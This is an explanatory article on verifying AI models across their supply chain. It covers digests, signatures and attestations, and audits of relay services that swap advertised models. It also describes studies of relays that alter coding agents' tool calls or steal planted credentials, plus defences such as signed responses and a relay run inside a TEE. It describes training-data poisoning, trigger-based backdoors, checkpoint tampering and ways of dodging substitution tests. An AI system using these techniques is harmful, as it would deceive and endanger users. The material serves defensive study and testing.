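# Model supply-chain attestation: what it can verify about an AI model, and what a gateway cannot

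## How a model reaches its user, and what a gateway and an attestation each see

Model supply-chain attestation is the practice of attaching signed, checkable claims to the materials and services behind an AI model: its training data, its training code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine what it computes) and the software that runs it. It comes from software security, where developers have long signed their programs so that users can tell a genuine copy from an altered one. Alterations are harder to spot in an AI model, because nobody can find a few changed numbers by reading through billions.

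Most organisations' applications send text to a model on somebody else's machines. Many organisations pass that traffic through a gateway, which is software between an application and one or more model providers that routes, logs, filters and bills requests. A gateway keeps a detailed record of what was sent and what came back. That record omits much of what happens upstream of the gateway, so it does not prove which model answered.

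### From training data to an answer

Heron is an imagined open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer starts with text from the web, which outsiders can tamper with. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a threat survey by an industry group, describes people who post false or malicious material online expecting crawlers to collect it. Inside the company, anyone who can write to the storage can edit the documents directly. An insider can also change the model more subtly, without editing any documents, by changing the percentages of training data drawn from each type of source (the survey's example is 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums). The developer can also misdescribe the data, and outsiders have few ways to check a claim like "trained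 on licensed text".

The training code relies on open-source packages, which rely on further packages, so people the developer has never met can affect a training run. One compromised Python package could alter the training data that passes through it. An engineer who can start a run from unreviewed local code could also write a backdoor into the model's architecture, so that certain behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present.

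A long training run saves its weights at intervals as checkpoints, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an attack in which an insider edits the most recent checkpoint and forces a restart, so that the run continues from the edited weights. The data and the training script could both still be what the developer believes they are.

A second company then takes Heron's final checkpoint and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples to produce an assistant for insurance claims. In an April 2025 post on model signing, Google notes that different teams, and potentially different companies, usually handle the original training, the fine-tuning and the application. The second company may fine-tune on poisoned examples without knowing it. It may also give the product a new name and never mention Heron.

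Somebody else, perhaps a hobbyist, stores each of the fine-tuned weights in fewer bits so that the model runs on smaller hardware. This step, called quantization, produces a new file with different numbers, often in a different format such as GGUF. The person doing the conversion can make a mistake or deliberately change more than the precision. The new file then goes to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face from which people download models, where the uploader chooses the name and writes the description. Anyone who steals the uploader's password could replace the file and keep its name. Some formats are also unsafe to open, such as Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary code on the user's machine before the model produces any output.

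Serving software loads the model file, adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), spreads requests over several copies of the model and may store answers for reuse. An attacker who can write to this store can send false answers to many users without changing the weights.

The provider, the company that sells access to the running model, decides which model runs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list what a provider might use in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized version, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. A provider may do this without intending fraud, for example by sending requests to a less busy variant when under heavy load.

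Honest providers differ from one another too. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, sorted 21 endpoints (network addresses where a model can be queried) that all offered the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Seventeen looked plain. Each of the other four did at least one of three things: it served weights of roughly 4 bits, added its own system prompt (according to its documentation), or ignored the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. These practices are not necessarily cheating, but each can change the model's output.

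The gateway itself comes last. If the application's owner runs it, it is one more program that can have bugs or come under an attacker's control. If a third party runs it as a service, it is called a relay, and that outside company can read and change everything that passes through it.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method of computing digests, gives a file that contains only the five letters "hello" a digest beginning 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalised, the digest begins 185f8db3. The full digest has 64 characters whether the file holds one word or 500 gigabytes of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. So if Heron's developer publishes a digest, anyone who downloads the weights can recompute it and check whether their copy matches the developer's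 byte for byte. This check depends on the published digest being authentic, and someone who can replace the file on a web page can often replace the digest beside it.

To deal with that, the developer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key approved this digest. But according to *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains, a bare signature conveys only a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier must agree separately on what that bit means. For example, one company may sign everything it builds while another signs only what has passed its tests, and a verifier cannot tell from the signatures which practice a company follows.

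An attestation writes the meaning down. In the SLSA model it has a subject (the artifact, identified by its digest), a predicate (the claim about that artifact) and a signature that shows who made the claim. For the quantized Heron, with the two "hello" digests standing in for real ones, it might look like this in simplified form:

```
subject:    heron-claims-4bit.gguf      digest 2cf24dba...
predicate:  converted from
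            heron-claims.safetensors    digest 185f8db3...
            with converter 3.1, setting 4-bit
signature:  build server, Example Ltd
```

The line that names the input file links this attestation to earlier ones. If one of them describes how heron-claims.safetensors was made from the original Heron, a verifier can follow the chain back file by file. An artifact's provenance is the record of where it came from and how its makers produced it, and its lineage is the part of that record that names the parent models. Because each claim names a digest, nobody can move it from one file to another. The position paper *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate that relies on this property and would allow, quarantine or block each incoming model according to the claims that arrive with it. The paper includes a plan for an evaluation but no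 results yet.

The signature does not make the predicate true. If an intruder controlled Example Ltd's build server and ran a doctored converter, the attestation would still verify, because the right key would have signed it. A claim signed automatically by a build system is usually more trustworthy than one an employee types in, since fewer people can falsify it, but the verifier relies on the signer in both cases.

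"Attestation" has a second sense, and SLSA warns against confusing the two. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the internet's main standards body, describes remote attestation as an exchange between three roles. A device produces signed evidence about its state, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. In AI serving, the device is typically a processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which code is running there. This process is more plainly called hardware attestation.

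The two senses of attestation differ most clearly in timing. A software attestation describes a past event, such as a conversion or a training run, and a verifier can check it years later. A hardware attestation describes the state of a machine, which may change within the hour, so Birkholz and colleagues treat freshness as a separate concept. A software attestation can show that a quantized file descends from Heron. Showing that a provider's server has loaded that file this afternoon requires a hardware attestation that covers the weights as well as the code.

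### What a gateway sees

LiteLLM, a gateway that companies can host themselves, gives applications a single address for more than 100 model providers. Its operator issues a virtual key to each user, team or project, with a budget, a rate limit and a list of permitted models. The gateway records the cost of every request, masks personal data, filters prompts and answers, and reroutes traffic when a provider has trouble. A gateway is well placed to do these jobs because everything it needs passes through it. To find out which team sent customer records to a model in March, a company would check the gateway's log, because a signature on a weights file doesn't record who used the model.

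However, the list of permitted models contains only names. A gateway can use it to refuse a request for a model that is not on the list, but not to detect when the provider answers a permitted request with a different model.

The provider returns text at a certain speed, along with token counts and a model name. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* gives a sample entry for a request to a model named "command" from the provider Cohere. The table lists the entry's main fields and adds a column for what each value is based on. Kong does not sort its fields this way, so that column is an inference from where a gateway could get each value.

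| Field | Sample value | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Request text | optional | Observed: the gateway handled it |
| Response text | optional | Observed: these words arrived, whatever wrote them |
| Request model | command | Observed: the name the gateway asked for |
| Provider name | cohere | The gateway's own label for the service it called |
| Response model | command | Asserted by the provider |
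| Prompt tokens | 14 | Asserted; the operator can recount them with the claimed model's tokenizer |
| Completion tokens | 21 | Asserted; the operator can recount the visible part |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 | Asserted; no recount is possible if the provider withholds the text |
| Time to first token | 631 ms | Observed: the gateway's clock |
| Full response time | 2,670 ms | Observed: the gateway's clock, network delay included |
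| Cost | 0 | Normally token counts multiplied by a price list, so no firmer than the counts |

The entry is an example, not a real request. It marks the answer as coming from the gateway's cache, and according to Kong's notes, the full response time would then be missing. The cache field is still useful because it lets the operator identify answers for which no model ran.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard still in development for such records, says that the provider name should reflect the logging software's best knowledge and may differ from the actual provider. The input token count should come from the provider's total where one exists. The conventions also call for the exact name of the model that responded, but a gateway can only copy that name from the response. The name will be correct if the provider is honest and its routing works.

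Asking the model what it is does not help much. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt stating that they were Meta's Llama, the accuracy of identifying them by name fell sharply. Without the false prompt, the models could usually give their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. Those models are now old, but the problem remains because a model's description of itself is only text, and the provider controls the instructions that shape it.

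Statistical tests over many answers can reveal more. *API-TAIL* scores a batch of answers, typically 200, against a local copy of the claimed model's weights, so it cannot test a model whose weights the auditor lacks. Its verdict applies to the endpoint over the whole batch. If a provider swaps the model for one request in ten, the swap is not visible in any single response, and so not in any single line of the log.

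### Four questions to ask of any check

People who call a model "verified" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

1. Are these the intended bytes?
2. Who produced them?
3. How did the producer make them?
4. How will the model behave?

A digest shows whether a model's bytes match a reference value, provided that value was obtained safely. Verifying who produced the model requires a signature and some confidence that nobody has stolen the signing key. Verifying how it was produced requires an attestation, and the more the attestation covers the better. Tan and colleagues propose that developers record dataset versions, training scripts and configuration, the software environment, a summary of the training settings, the type of hardware and checksums of the logs, all tied to the digest of the finished model. A gateway that sees only traffic cannot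 verify the bytes, the producer or the process. It could fetch an attestation and check it, but the evidence would then come from the signer or the chip.

Integrity checks do not establish how a model behaves, and Tan and colleagues state that these checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor. If an attestation includes test results, a buyer learns that a named party claims to have run certain tests on exactly these bytes. That is useful, but the tests would not have revealed a backdoor if its trigger never came up in them.

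Google's post goes further, claiming that if the training infrastructure is sound, signing the model during training and checking the signature at every later step guarantees that each user can trust it. This is about right if trust means knowing who produced the model and that its bytes are unchanged, but too strong if trust includes how the model behaves. A developer with a perfectly secure cluster can train on poisoned web pages and sign the resulting model in good faith, and every later signature check will pass.

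The gateway has evidence about behaviour that a signature lacks, because it records the responses to real prompts. If the refusal rate doubles overnight, the operator has good reason to contact the provider, but cannot tell from the log whether the change was in the weights, the system prompt, or a filter between the model and the gateway.

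## Relay services that advertise one model and may serve another

A relay's customer pays for a model by name, but the relay decides which model receives each request. Many customers use relays for the lower price, and others because the developer does not sell in their country. OpenAI, for example, offers no direct access from China, Russia or Iran. A relay that sends some requests to a cheaper model keeps the difference in cost, and the customer still receives plausible text.

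Academic research has come to depend on these services. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the code behind published papers for what they call shadow APIs, relays that resell access to closed models through their own accounts, get round regional restrictions and do not document where they send requests. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) They found 17, used in 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

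### Testing a model from the outside

A customer who doubts a relay can check its answers for an output fingerprint, a pattern that distinguishes one model from others. The tester puts the same questions to many known models, records features such as length, style and typical mistakes, and trains a classifier to match new answers to a model. The classifier can only identify models it was trained on, and it is unreliable at distinguishing near copies. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish original models from versions quantized to 8 bits per weight. In all eight pairings, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

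An equality test checks whether a relay's answers differ from those of a trusted copy of the advertised model, without identifying the model the relay serves. The tester sends both the same prompts and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The tester then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large. Cai and colleagues tried this on Llama models with 70 billion weights. When quantized versions supplied a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. Honest providers can also fail the test because their serving software differs.

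Knowledge-boundary questions are about facts at the edge of what a model knows. Nearly every model can name the capital of France, and none can reliably give the population of a tiny hamlet. For some facts between these extremes, one model gives the same answer every time, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) generates such questions by querying the official model. It measures how often that model contradicts its own earlier answers, and flags a relay only if the relay disagrees with those answers significantly more often. In trials on 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms.

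The most exact comparison is a token-by-token rerun. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes Token-DiFR, in which a tester with the same weights, settings and seed works out which token the model should have chosen at each step. More than 98% of tokens agree, and the rest differ because hardware rounds numbers and different machines add them in different orders. About 300 tokens are enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider has quantized the model to 4 bits.

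The tests need very different access, which largely decides who can use them:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Output fingerprint | Text from the relay, and earlier samples from every model the classifier should recognise |
| Equality test | Text from the relay and from the official API or a trusted copy, at the same settings |
| Knowledge-boundary questions | Text from the relay and from the official API |
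| Token probabilities | A relay that returns the probability of each token, and the model's weights |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the settings and the seed; at temperature zero the seed is unnecessary |

Cai and colleagues consider token probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, but a provider can stop returning them. Token-DiFR suits open-weight models, but shadow APIs mostly sell closed ones. A customer cannot use Token-DiFR on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not release the weights.

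### Measurements of relays on the market

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular shadow APIs between September and December 2025. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to check eight models at each, 24 endpoints in all, and 11 failed. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini, for example, matched the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

Some of the 11 failures are weak evidence of cheating. In four of them, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and such a substitution is unlikely to save money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small is very unlikely to score so well, so the fingerprint probably misidentified the model, though it may have correctly detected a difference from the official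 GPT-5. In a test on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, but the test covered only three of the eight models.

An endpoint could pass the fingerprint check and still perform badly. The Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints at all three services passed, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. They found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate one.

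*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial relays with a system called GateScope. The system sends 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and requires the model to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. A classifier then identifies the model from features such as the number and length of the steps and the final answer. It correctly identified 97% of GPT-5's responses through the official API. For the nine relays that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. A relay could lower its score without replacing the model by adding its own system prompt to every request, so these percentages don't measure how much of a relay's traffic GPT-5 served.

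GateScope also checked the relays' bills for GPT-4o. Eight relays charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied. One charged 7.6% more, and another 62.8% more.

### Twenty relays in October 2026

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 relays with the official services for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The researchers found candidates by asking four chatbots for recommendations and by searching community lists and the web. To qualify, a relay generally had to let an individual sign up in English and pay by card or PayPal, with a deposit of at most $15. Ten of the relays charged less than 95% of the official price on average, and the other ten charged about the same or more. The sample is not random, because the first batch contained only two cheap relays and the researchers expanded it after a pilot on four more.

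The test builds on the knowledge-boundary idea but scores answers as right or wrong. From 96 candidates, the researchers chose 25 questions for each model, picking ones that the official version usually got right and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each relay and the official API each question five times, usually on the same day. They flagged a relay when its accuracy differed from the official model's by more than chance would readily explain, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

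To learn what this test could detect, they mixed stored answers from the official models with answers from cheaper models in known proportions, and ran the test on 1,000 simulated relays for each mixture. The table shows how often the test flagged a relay.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
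| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 54% | >99% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

The test never raised a flag when there was no substitution. It is weak against GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model whose training data run later than Astra's, so questions about recent events do not distinguish the two. A relay could send a quarter of its Astra traffic to Luna and almost always pass. The figures also somewhat overstate the test's accuracy, because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitute-model answers they used to evaluate it.

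In the first round, 7 of the 10 low-price relays and 2 of the 10 others received a flag for at least one model. If price made no difference, a difference at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time (p=0.07), so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The flagged relays also varied widely in how far their scores were from the official model's. One low-price relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly when the official model answered all of them, while another received a flag for a gap of less than 6 percentage points.

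Wu and colleagues stress that a difference in answers does not identify the model that ran. In their early pilot, Opus got 6 of 40 questions right when instructed to decline any it could not answer, and 20 of 40 after the researchers removed that instruction. A relay that adds instructions, reduces the reasoning effort or reuses stored answers could therefore fail the test while serving the model it advertises. One of the two flagged relays in the higher price group appears to wrap every request in instructions for a coding assistant, which may explain its flag.

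The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Five lost their flag and two gained one. Three of the five had shown gaps of under 9 points, so small fluctuations could explain them. Other changes were much larger. One relay that charges the official price had matched Astra in the first round and fell 25 points behind in the second. In some of its answers, the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature was still to come, while other answers to the same question were correct. A customer would see this pattern if part of the traffic went to an older model. The researchers did not retest the official APIs against themselves, so it is unknown how many of the changes were due to noise.

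For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. For one short question, the official API reported 36 tokens and three of these relays reported about 4,400. Either a hidden system prompt of fixed length or false accounting would explain the surplus. The researchers could compare charges with account balances at six relays, and the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent at all six. Only one of those six had a large surplus, so it is the only relay whose customers certainly paid for the extra tokens. This relay would have passed GateScope's comparison of charges with reported tokens, because its bill matches its own count. Relays can also alter more than answers and bills. Four returned tool calls that the request had forbidden.

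### How many questions a test needs

Partial substitution is hard to detect mainly for statistical reasons. Suppose that the official model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and the substitute 40%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest relay (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one (the power). A standard approximation gives the number of questions, n, to put to each side:

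```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here p₁ is the official model's accuracy and p₂ the relay's, while 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. If the relay replaces the model for every request, p₂ is 0.4:

```
n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.5²  ≈ 10
```

If it replaces one request in ten, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85:

```
n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05²  ≈ 680
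```

The gap in accuracy is ten times smaller, and the formula divides by the square of the gap. The approximation is rough for very small samples, so a careful tester would ask more than ten questions even in the first case. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. A tester learns less from five answers to one question than from answers to five different questions, so the 125 answers that Wu and colleagues aimed to collect for each combination count as fewer than 125 in this formula.

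A tester can reduce the number of answers needed by choosing questions with a wider accuracy gap between the models. When Haiku replaced a tenth of Opus's answers in the simulations above, the test detected it 94% of the time with about 125 answers a side, because the official Opus got nearly everything right and the researchers had selected questions that the cheaper models tended to miss. It also helps to measure more than whether each answer is right. *API-TAIL*, which uses the claimed model's weights to measure how improbable each response is, detected substitution of one request in ten at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 plain, honest endpoints. For closed models, Fang and colleagues report a 95% detection rate at 15% substitution, in simulations with two queries per question.

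### Evasion and repeated testing

These calculations assume that the relay treats a tester like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends only those to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that fingerprints can also be imitated. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only test reliably catches a determined provider, and they suggest hardware attestation for stronger proof.

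Even so, a customer has good reason to keep testing, because much substitution may be crude. Wu and colleagues flagged six relays in both rounds of testing using only factual and reasoning questions. Testing is also cheap. Fang and colleagues put the cost of checking a GPT-6 Astra endpoint at about $0.67 once the questions exist. Their questions look like ordinary requests, and a tester can generate new ones, which makes them harder for a relay to recognise. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to mix a few test questions into their normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests.

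Repeating a weak test makes it more likely to catch a dishonest relay, but also more likely to flag an honest one. When a relay uses Haiku for a tenth of the answers that should come from Astra, one round has a 47% chance of catching it, and five independent rounds have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. With a 5% false-alarm rate per round, an honest relay has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 rounds, so a customer should test again after a first flag before accusing anyone.

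Regular testing should also deter substitution, since it limits how much a relay can gain without being noticed. A relay that replaces one random request in ten saves at most about a tenth of what it pays for the model, and saving more means replacing more requests, which is easier to detect. But none of these studies measured whether relays substitute models less often when their customers test them, and the effect must depend on what a relay loses when it is caught. A company with a public name and long contracts could lose most of its business, while the anonymous operator of a shadow API can close the service and open another under a new name.

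## Relays that changed tool calls, and a relay that proves which code it runs

A relay that swaps models gives its customer a worse answer, but a relay can do more damage if the customer runs an agent, a program through which a model acts on a computer. The model returns tool calls, which are structured instructions to run a command, install a software package or edit a file. The agent carries them out on the user's machine. If a relay alters a tool call on the way back, the agent runs the altered version with the user's permissions.

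### Why a relay holds the plaintext

Applications connect to model providers over TLS, the encryption used for ordinary web traffic. TLS protects a connection between two machines, so when an application connects directly to a provider, nobody in between can read the messages or alter them unnoticed.

A relay's customer enters the relay's address in place of the provider's. The customer's encrypted connection then ends at the relay, which decrypts the request, picks an account with a provider and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The response returns by the same route. The relay therefore holds every request and response as plaintext (unencrypted text), so its operator can read or change them without breaking any encryption.

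A relay can change the messages it passes between a customer and a model provider even when both connections are secure. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) points out that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the customer and the model, so the customer cannot cryptographically verify that the response they receive is the one the model produced.

### What 428 relays did

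Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), whose *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* draws on the full paper, the researchers ran a coding agent through each relay on an isolated machine and gave it realistic programming tasks. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also planted canary credentials, in this case logins for Amazon's cloud service AWS, in the traffic to see whether anyone would use them.

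The researchers counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it turned a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control. One paid relay and eight free ones did so. In 17 cases, all on free relays, somebody used a canary credential after it had passed through a relay. Somebody also emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 after its private key had passed through a free relay.

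Two of the free relays injected code only under certain conditions. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other changed tool calls only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking the user, and only in certain kinds of project. Both would have passed a short test, and other relays may have had conditions that the researchers never met, so the count of nine is a minimum.

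The figures don't show that paid relays are safer. One in 28 paid relays is 3.6% and eight in 400 free ones is 2%, but a single case is too few to compare. No paid relay led to the use of a canary credential, but a sample of 28 would have about a 30% chance of containing no case even if paid relays were as bad as free ones in this respect.

An honest operator can also expose its customers, because relays buy from other relays. In the paper's example, cited by Crosley, a Taobao reseller buys from an aggregator, which buys from another relay service, which sends the request to the company running the model. Each of them can read and change everything, and the customer sees only the first. To test how easily an unsafe relay gets into such a chain, Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured relays as decoys. Other people's relays sent about 2 billion tokens through them. The traffic exposed 99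 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking the user, so whoever controlled the decoy could have run commands on the users' machines.

### Why another study found no injections

Wu and colleagues also checked the responses of their 20 relays for malicious additions. They sent 50 requests for code and installation instructions per relay and model, then repeated this in a second round. An automatic screen flagged 91 of the 3,332 relay responses for review, and the reviewers judged all 91 harmless.

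Unlike the requests of Liu and colleagues, each of these was sent without earlier conversation and contained no secrets. The researchers read the commands in the answers but never executed a tool call. A relay that alters tool calls only when an agent is at work would probably have left the answers unchanged, and one that copies credentials would have had none to copy.

The relays also came from different markets. Wu and colleagues tested only paid relays, while Liu and colleagues found eight of their nine cases among free ones. Only the 28 paid relays in Liu and colleagues' study are a fair comparison. If one paid relay in 28 injects code, a random sample of 20 has a 48% chance of including no relay that does.

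Wu and colleagues calculate that the true rate of confirmed injections in their workload is below 0.09% of responses, assuming that the responses are independent. But a customer choosing a relay needs to know what share of relays inject. The study found no case among about 20 relays, so even if the sample were random and the screen perfect, the share in the market they sampled could still be as high as roughly 14%.

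### Defences on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that customers can install on their own. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A log keeps a copy of each request and response for later investigation. The researchers tested these defences on attack samples they generated themselves, not on relays on the market.

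| Defence | Altered commands | Swapped packages | Attacks that wait for a condition | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

Every attack the researchers designed around the gate's rules got through, although the gate otherwise looks close to perfect. Anomaly screening would raise about 20 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 300 tool calls, and few users would keep reading them carefully. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the screen caught 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

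Both defences have to judge a tool call by its appearance because the customer has no original to compare it with. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, similarly concluded that lists of permitted commands and review by a second language model reduce tampering but do not eliminate it. None of these measures detects a relay that copies secrets and changes nothing. Customers can limit that harm by keeping credentials out of the traffic, and can limit the harm from altered commands by never letting an agent run commands without approval when it uses a relay they do not control.

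### Signatures from the provider

Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, much as mail servers sign outgoing email under the DKIM standard. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool's name and arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a nonce, which is a random number the client sends with its request. The agent would check the signature before running anything. A relay could not reuse an old signed response, because its nonce would not match the one in the new request.

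A valid signature would prove that the provider's key signed exactly this tool call, under this model name, in response to this nonce. Such signatures would also stop most of the model substitution that customers now try to detect with statistics. A relay cannot produce OpenAI's signature for an answer from another company's model, and if it used a cheaper OpenAI model, the signed model name would reveal the substitution.

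Several things would remain unproved:

- The relay may have changed the request. A provider can honestly sign its answer to a prompt that the customer never wrote, unless the signature covers the request as well.
- The relay may have copied secrets, since it reads the request before the provider signs anything.
- The provider may have run a different model from the one it names. The signature makes that claim attributable, but it is still only a claim.
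- The bill may be wrong. Wu and colleagues note that even a signed token count does not establish that anybody counted correctly.
- The tool call may be harmful, because models make mistakes and the provider signs those too.

Providers usually stream a response in pieces, and an agent may act on an early tool call before the response ends. If the signature arrives with the last piece, the agent can't check it before acting on that call.

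A relay could also strip the signature and tell its customers that the provider doesn't sign. An IETF Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not an adopted standard, would have each provider declare in its domain records whether it signs every response, so that a missing signature from a provider that does would be evidence of tampering. In a simpler scheme, used by the software package *llm_sign*, the provider signs both the request and the response with the key that already secures its website. Both schemes work only if providers take part.

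In April 2026 Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. Fu and colleagues described the same gap in July, and Crosley, revising the post on 2 October, still described provider signatures as a future development. Some relays publish records of their own. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes an experimental field in which the relay reports how it handled a request, and Phala, which runs a gateway inside protected hardware, issues signed receipts tied to the request. Both kinds of record come from the intermediary, not the model's developer.

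Slow adoption is unsurprising because the provider would pay for the signatures, while much of the benefit would go to people who buy access from resellers, some of whom the provider doesn't want to serve. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more generally that defences have to suit the incentives of users, relays and providers.

### How AEGIS proves which code a relay runs

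*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a relay that needs nothing from the provider. The code that handles plaintext runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), out of the operator's reach. Everything else, including customer accounts, scheduling and billing, stays on the operator's ordinary machine, the host. The prototype uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE.

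The procedure runs as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the protected part, the recipe for building it and its measurement (the digest of the finished code image). The operator signs them together and enters them in a transparency log, a public append-only record.
2. The client reads the source, builds it with the same recipe, checks that the measurement comes out the same, and stores it.
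3. The operator loads the image into the TEE, and the platform measures what it has actually loaded.
4. A small program on the client's machine, called the sidecar, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE and sends a nonce.
5. The code in the TEE obtains a quote, a statement signed by the platform, and returns it to the sidecar.
6. The sidecar checks the quote. If every check passes, it sends the request. If any fails, it sends nothing.
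7. The protected code asks the host which account to use, forwards the request to the provider unchanged and returns the answer unchanged. It reports only token counts, status and timing to the host.

In simplified form, with the digests from the earlier example standing in for real ones, a quote might look like this:

```
measurement:   2cf24dba...    the loaded relay code
nonce:         7719403826     the client's random number
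certificate:   185f8db3...    the key for this connection
debugging:     off
signature:     AWS Nitro platform
```

Each line prevents a particular deception. Without the nonce, an operator could load the honest code once, save the quote and show it to clients forever. The certificate's digest shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the measured code. Otherwise, an operator could run the honest code in one place, fetch a fresh quote from it and connect the client to a different program. Debugging has to be off because it would let the operator look inside the running program.

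When the client checks the quote matters as much as the quote itself. Some existing gateways in TEEs let the client check a proof after the response arrives, when it has already sent its plaintext. In AEGIS, the client checks before sending it. The check also covers streamed answers, because every piece travels over the connection that the sidecar has verified. However, this gives the client nothing to show a third party later, whereas a signed receipt can serve as evidence for months.

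The host also cannot redirect a request to an address of its own. The code image contains a fixed list of provider addresses, and the host can only choose an entry by name.

### What the tests found

Xie and colleagues ran four kinds of attack against an ordinary relay: altered commands, swapped packages, attacks that wait for a condition, and theft of secrets. All four succeeded. The same attacks failed against AEGIS because each requires plaintext, and the host has none. A recording of the host's network traffic during a live response contained only encrypted data. They also built a formal model of the protocol and removed its checks one at a time, which confirmed that each was necessary.

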